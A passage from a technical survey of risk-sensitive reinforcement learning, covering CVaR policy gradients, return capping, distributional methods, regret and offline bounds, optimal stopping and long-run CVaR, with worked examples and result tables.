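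Here, as in the tree, the reward comes all at once, so the total is zero until then and there are no past rewards to remember. How much an entropic policy loses therefore depends on when rewards arrive as well as on how tight the bound is. Problems with many small random rewards tend to have tight bounds, but past rewards also carry the most information in those problems.

In Cliff, maximising the EVaR bound gives worse VaR and CVaR than ignoring risk. At level 0.05, the policy with the best EVaR has a VaR of 0, while the risk-neutral policy has 0.53. At level 0.1, the policy with the best EVaR has a CVaR of −0.08, compared with 0.08 for the risk-neutral policy and 0.11 for the best policy on the front. Evaluating the true measure for each policy on the front and choosing the best avoids this, and takes almost no extra computation.

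### The missing optimum for CVaR

For CVaR in the inventory problem, Marthe and colleagues report these values:

| Method | Level 0.05 | Level 0.1 | Level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimality front | 32.54 | 35.56 | 45.03 |
| entropic bound | 32.28 | 35.46 | 45.03 |
| expected return | 31.45 | 34.68 | 44.74 |
| nested CVaR | 30.00 | 33.80 | 44.89 |

At level 0.05, the front improves on the risk-neutral policy by 3.5% and on the entropic bound by 0.8%. The comparison has no exact optimum for CVaR, so it is unknown whether 32.54 is close to the best possible value. The gap at three quarters of the mean is more relevant to this question than the twentyfold gap in the threshold probability. At three quarters of the mean, a policy with memory can halve a failure probability of about 9%, and CVaR at levels of 0.05 and 0.1 averages over outcomes in that region. The twentyfold gap concerns events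 with a probability of one in 100,000, which hardly affect an average over the worst 5%.

The missing number would be easy to compute with the running-total method, because all prices and costs are whole numbers and ten periods can produce only several hundred different totals.

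## Learning tail-averse policies from samples

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to try a policy, record the returns and adjust the policy. This is slow for CVaR, which depends on rare outcomes. At level 0.05, CVaR averages only the worst 5% of returns, which is fifty runs in a thousand.

### The CVaR policy gradient

Suppose a policy chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on parameters θ, such as neural network weights. A policy-gradient method estimates how a small change in θ would affect the objective, then moves θ in the direction that improves it. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived the gradient of CVaR in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*.

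The threshold form gives a short derivation. Let P_θ(τ) be the probability of a run τ, and X(τ) its return. Then

CVaR_α(X) = max over z of ( z − (1/α) · Σ P_θ(τ) · (z − X(τ))⁺ ).

At the best z, a small change in z has no first-order effect, so one can differentiate with z held fixed. The derivative of P_θ(τ) is P_θ(τ) times the derivative of its logarithm, which turns the sum back into an average:

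∇CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) · E[ (X − z) · 1{X ≤ z} · ∇log P_θ(τ) ], with z = VaR_α(X).

The probability of a run is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on θ. The last factor is therefore Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t), which the agent can compute without a model.

To estimate the gradient, the agent runs the policy N times, takes the return at rank αN (rounded up) as z, and averages over the runs with returns at or below z. Using a sample quantile biases the estimate slightly, but Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N and that the resulting algorithm converges to a local optimum. Their proofs assume that the return has a continuous distribution.

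The formula also works on the tree at level 0.5. Suppose the agent gambles at H with probability q = 0.5, so that its VaR is 10. A failed gamble has probability 0.05 and falls 10 short, while a safe run through H has probability 0.25 and falls 1 short. The derivative of log P_θ with respect to q is 1/q = 2 for a gamble and −1/(1 − q) = −2 for a safe choice. The gradient is

2 · [ 0.05 · (−10) · 2 + 0.25 · (−1) · (−2) ] = −1,

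which matches the slope of the policy's CVaR, 9 − q. The agent should gamble less.

Subtracting any constant from X leaves the average gradient of the expected return unchanged, but for CVaR the constant has to be VaR, because changing θ also moves the edge of the tail. Leaving z out gives a gradient of −9 in this example. Lowering every payoff by 20 would not change how any plans compare, but the gradient without z would become +7, and the agent would learn to gamble more.

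### Blindness to success

Only the worst fraction α of the runs affects the estimate of the CVaR gradient. A successful gamble that returns 40 has a weight of zero, so the agent learns nothing from it directly. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem "blindness to success" and proves that, under certain conditions, it traps the learner in a local optimum. Early in training, some high returns come from good actions and others from luck, and the estimate leaves out both.

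The gradient can also vanish. Suppose the level is 0.05 and the agent on the tree gambles with probability q above 0.5. Returns of 0 then have a probability above 0.05 and make up the whole tail, so X − z is zero for every run in the tail. More samples do not help, because the policy's true CVaR is 0 for every q from 0.5 to 1. A learner that starts in this range therefore gets no gradient toward the safe plan, which has a CVaR of 9.

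Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, soft risk, begins by optimising the expected return and gradually lowers the level. On the tree, the agent would first learn to gamble, but at every level between 0.1 and 0.6 following the gradient makes the safe option more likely, so a slow enough schedule would reach the safe plan before the gradient can vanish. Greenberg and colleagues also sample dangerous conditions more often, which requires some control over the environment's randomness. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, object that starting from the expected return can leave the learner stuck near the risk-neutral policy when the cautious one is very different.

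*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. This is most useful when the risk-neutral and CVaR objectives require the same action in most states, since the risk-neutral part can then learn those actions from all the data.

### Return capping

Mead and colleagues keep every run but cap its return X at C, and maximise E[min(X, C)]. For a fixed threshold z, maximising the threshold form of CVaR means minimising the expected shortfall below z, E[(z − X)⁺]. Since (z − X)⁺ = z − min(X, z), this is the same as maximising the mean return capped at z. If C is the VaR of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the capped mean also maximises CVaR.

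On the tree with a cap of C = 10, the safe plan has a capped mean of 9.5 and the gamble plan has 9. A successful gamble now counts as 10 instead of being discarded. The agent can also receive a reward at every step, equal to the increase in min(running total, C). Without discounting, this is the reward Muni and colleagues use in their recursion.

The right cap is unknown in advance, so the algorithm moves C a little towards the current policy's VaR after each batch of runs. This alone would not solve the vanishing gradient, because at level 0.05 an agent that always gambles has a VaR of 0, and with a cap of 0 every run has the same capped return. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap. The CVaR of any known policy is a valid minimum, because it cannot exceed the best CVaR, which cannot exceed the VaR of the best policy. If the agent knows that some policy guarantees 1, it can set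 the minimum to 1. The capped mean is then 1 for the safe plan and 0.9 for the gamble plan, so the gradient favours the safe plan.

They compared return capping with two alternatives. One was the plain CVaR gradient, and the other trained proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on only the worst runs. In one test, an agent crosses a maze by a short path past a guard or a longer path around it. Each step costs 1 and reaching the goal pays 16. The guard is present with probability 0.2 and then imposes a random cost with a mean of 32. The table shows where six training runs per method ended up at level 0.05:

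| Method | Path around the guard (best CVaR) | Path past the guard | Goal not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO on the worst runs | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| plain CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In a smaller maze with discrete positions, PPO on the worst runs also found the best path every time, but return capping needed only about half as many steps of experience. In a betting game where each bet wins with probability 0.8, the plain gradient learned to bet almost nothing and got a CVaR near zero. Return capping reached a higher CVaR, which the favourable odds should allow.

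Setting the minimum cap to the VaR of the best policy is correct in theory, but it worked worst in both mazes. The agent settled on the shorter path past the guard and stopped exploring. A low cap makes the agent indifferent to the length of its path at first, which gives it time to find the path around the guard. In a simulated moon landing, a minimum based on a very cautious policy did not work reliably, so the researchers had to use the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy, which took 400,000 steps to learn.

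### Adding a quantile term

CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels up to α, and VaR can be learned recursively from every observed move. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, therefore maximise a weighted sum of CVaR and this average of VaR. The two are equal for any given policy, so the sum keeps the same goal while combining two ways of estimating the gradient, one of which also uses the good runs.

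The VaR recursion optimises each level separately, and different levels may require different plans, so Luo and Delage adapt it to train a single Markov policy. They report much better sample efficiency than with the plain CVaR gradient. Like most policy-gradient methods for CVaR, theirs excludes policies with memory. In the example with state M, this restriction limits CVaR at level 0.2 to 9 instead of 9.5. Mead and colleagues avoid the restriction by giving the policy the running total as an input.

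### Why learning the whole distribution is not enough

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of the return for every state and action. Since CVaR is easy to compute from a distribution, many researchers let the agent pick the action whose return has the highest CVaR. The learned distributions then satisfy

Z(s, a) = R + γ · Z(S', A'), where A' maximises CVaR_α( Z(S', a') ) over a',

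with equality meaning that both sides have the same distribution.

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, showed that this rule can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. For example, suppose the tree also lets the agent decline to play and take a guaranteed 8.5, and the level is 0.5. At H, the gamble has a CVaR of 24, so the rule keeps the gamble's distribution. At the start, playing then yields 0, 10 or 40, with a CVaR of 8, so the agent declines.

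| Policy | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| decline | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| play, safe at H | 9 | 9 |
| play, gamble at H | 8 | 10 |

Declining is not the best choice in either column. The rule's calculation at H leaves out the payment at T, so the rule does not find the best static plan. It also does not find the best nested plan, because at the start it uses the CVaR of the whole distribution instead of the CVaR of the later values.

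Lim and Malik fix this by tracking a threshold and updating it after every reward, as in the running-total method. The agent uses the learned distributions to pick the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the current threshold. With a threshold of 10 on the tree, it chooses the safe action at H and gets the best static CVaR.

They prove that an optimal CVaR policy is a fixed point of the new rule, meaning that the rule leaves it unchanged. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that they consider the special case where some Markov policy is optimal. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that they do not prove convergence and that they take the threshold from the learned distribution, which may be wrong.

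The example with state M shows why the last objection matters. At level 0.2, an agent that always plays safe has a VaR of 9. If it uses 9 as its threshold, playing safe after earning nothing leaves no shortfall, and every choice after earning 10 meets the threshold. The agent therefore has no reason to change its policy, and its CVaR stays at 9. The plan with a CVaR of 9.5 requires a threshold of 19, which the agent never tries.

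### Distributions and tail probabilities on enlarged states

When the state includes the running total, choosing actions no longer conflicts with measuring risk. For a fixed threshold, the objective is an ordinary expectation, so the planner can discard the distributions of worse actions without losing the best plan. Muni and colleagues credit Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues with a 2025 distributional dynamic programming method of this kind, which covers a broad class of objectives, including static risk measures.

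Ju-Hyun Kim and Seungki Min's 2024 method stores less than a full distribution. As Luo and Delage describe it, the method uses the state and the running total to predict the probability that a run will end in the tail, then multiplies each reward by that probability. If the prediction takes the latest reward into account, the weighted rewards add up on average to the tail's contribution to the mean, by the tower property. All runs contribute to learning, including those that end well.

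In 2026 they turned the idea into a recursion with two functions, a tail probability and a tail value. For a fixed policy and threshold z, one can write them as follows. Let k be the reward so far, P(s, k) the probability that the return will be at most z, and V(s, k) the mean of the remaining reward, counted only in runs that end at or below z. Then

P(s, k) = Σ p(s' | s, a) · P(s', k + r),

V(s, k) = Σ p(s' | s, a) · [ r · P(s', k + r) + V(s', k + r) ].

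If z is the policy's VaR, its CVaR is (V + z · (α − P))/α, where P and V are the values at the start. For the gamble plan at level 0.5, z is 10, P is 0.6 and V is 5, so CVaR is 8, as before. Muni and colleagues point out that the method needs two learned functions instead of one and handles only runs with a fixed number of steps.

### From static CVaR to ordinary learning

The running-total method also covers the optimized certainty equivalents, max over z of (z + E[u(X − z)]) for a concave utility u. These include CVaR, ERM and a version of mean minus variance. They suit learning because fixing z leaves an ordinary expected-reward problem on the enlarged state. At the end of a run, the agent receives u(−y), where y is the amount still needed to reach z. The agent knows exactly how y changes, so it only has to learn the original transitions and rewards. A search over z can then use any algorithm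 with a guarantee for expected reward as a subroutine.

Bastani, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first bounds on regret for a general class of objectives that includes CVaR. The level α affects such bounds in two ways, which a 2026 result separates. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that never sees its rewards. After each run, a person says whether it was better than a fixed reference run, and an adversary may reverse up to C of the answers. Rewards depend linearly on d known features, and κ measures how clearly the answers reflect them. With known transition probabilities, the regret over K runs is at most of the order

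(d/κ) · √(K/α) + d·C/(κα),

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms.

Both terms follow from the reweighting form. CVaR can multiply the probability of a run by up to 1/α, so a deliberate error concentrated on the worst runs can count 1/α times as much. But the new probabilities must add to 1, which keeps the mean square of the multiplier at or below 1/α, so random errors grow only by a factor of √(1/α). When no answers are false, this bound implies that CVaR at level 0.05 needs about 20 times as many runs as the mean to reach the same average regret. If the agent also has to learn the transition probabilities, Ni and Lai's bound gains a term proportional to √K/α, which can raise that factor to 400.

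Sometimes new runs are too dangerous or expensive, and the agent has only records of what another policy did. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithms with guarantees for this offline setting that cover the whole family of optimized certainty equivalents, in both static and nested form. The algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they lower the estimated value of actions with little data, so that the agent does not choose an action just because a few records look good by chance.

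Their bounds on the loss shrink as the number of recorded runs grows, and lower bounds show how much of the difficulty is unavoidable for any algorithm. One factor in the bounds is coverage, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often that state-action pair appears in the records. Another is the steepest slope of u, which limits how much an error in the return can affect the objective. With T steps and rewards between 0 and 1, this slope is 1 for the mean, 1/α for CVaR and exp(βT) for ERM. For 20 steps, it is 20 for CVaR at level 0.05 and about 485 million for ERM with β = 1. The sample bounds for recursive ERM also grow exponentially.

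### Optimal stopping

In some problems, such as exercising an option or accepting an offer for a house, the agent decides only when to stop and receives a single reward when it does. In *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, Jeong and Hong (2026) prove that achieving the best CVaR in these problems does not require enlarging the state. The running total is zero until the agent stops, so for a fixed threshold the shortfall depends only on the current state and time. One still has to search over the threshold, but some Markov stopping rule is optimal among all stopping rules.

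Stopping problems also allow a better gradient estimate. The agent's decisions do not affect how prices or offers evolve, so the payoff of every stopping time can be computed from one recorded path. Jeong and Hong's algorithm, DIOS, sums the shortfalls at all possible stopping times, weighting each by the gradient of the policy's probability of stopping then. It can therefore learn about bad stopping times even from a path on which the agent stopped at a good one. Like soft risk, the algorithm starts by optimizing the mean and gradually lowers the risk level.

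They tested it on options to buy the most expensive of several assets for 100 on any of ten dates. The table gives the average CVaR at level 0.2 over ten training runs when all assets start at 110. A run counts as collapsed if the policy learned to exercise almost immediately.

| Method | 20 assets | 50 assets | 200 assets | Collapsed runs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIOS | 42.0 | 60.4 | 89.4 | 0 |
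| CVaR with a quantile term | 41.9 | 60.2 | 89.4 | 0 |
| return capping | 41.6 | 59.1 | 86.6 | 0 |
| plain CVaR gradient | 32.2 | 60.2 | 81.4 | 4 |
| mixture policy | 25.8 | 60.3 | 81.3 | 6 |

DIOS had the highest average in all 24 configurations, but its lead over Luo and Delage's method was statistically significant in only five. The difference in training time was clearer, at about 12 seconds for DIOS and 50 to 60 for Luo and Delage's method.

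The experiment also compares the earlier remedies, whose main benefit here is reliability. With 50 assets, where no run collapsed, the plain gradient did slightly better than return capping. Jeong and Hong set the minimum cap from the VaR that DIOS had achieved. A cap near the optimum worked worst in the mazes, so a lower one might have given better results here too.

### The CVaR of long-run one-step cost

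A factory manager may care less about the total cost over many years than about how bad the expensive days are. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, study the CVaR of the cost of a single step once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. In terms of rewards, the threshold form turns each reward r into

z − (1/α) · (z − r)⁺.

For a fixed z, maximising the long-run average of these adjusted rewards is an ordinary average-reward problem. Each adjusted reward depends only on the current step, so the agent does not need to remember a running total.

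The threshold z still has to equal the VaR of the long-run rewards, which changes whenever the policy does. Wang, Cao and colleagues update z, a table of action values and the policy along a single run. After each step, they move z up if the cost was above it and down if the cost was below it. They use the adjusted costs to update the table, and shift the policy slowly towards the best action in it. The policy has to change more slowly than z so that z can track the VaR.

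The threshold and the table provably track their correct values as the policy changes. The policy itself is guaranteed to converge only to a locally optimal policy, and only if it gets close enough to one late enough in training and the best action in each state is strictly better than the others. A 2025 method by Rojas and Lee converges to the best CVaR, but requires the agent to keep updating all state-action pairs at balanced rates. In experiments on machine replacement and energy storage, the new method came closer to the best CVaR on average.

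This objective cannot replace the CVaR of a total. It treats ten breakdowns spread over a year the same as ten in a row, although only a run of ten might bankrupt the factory. It also does not account for luck evening out over time. An agent that earns 10 for each head in a series of coin flips has a one-step CVaR of 0 at level 0.5, however long the series is.
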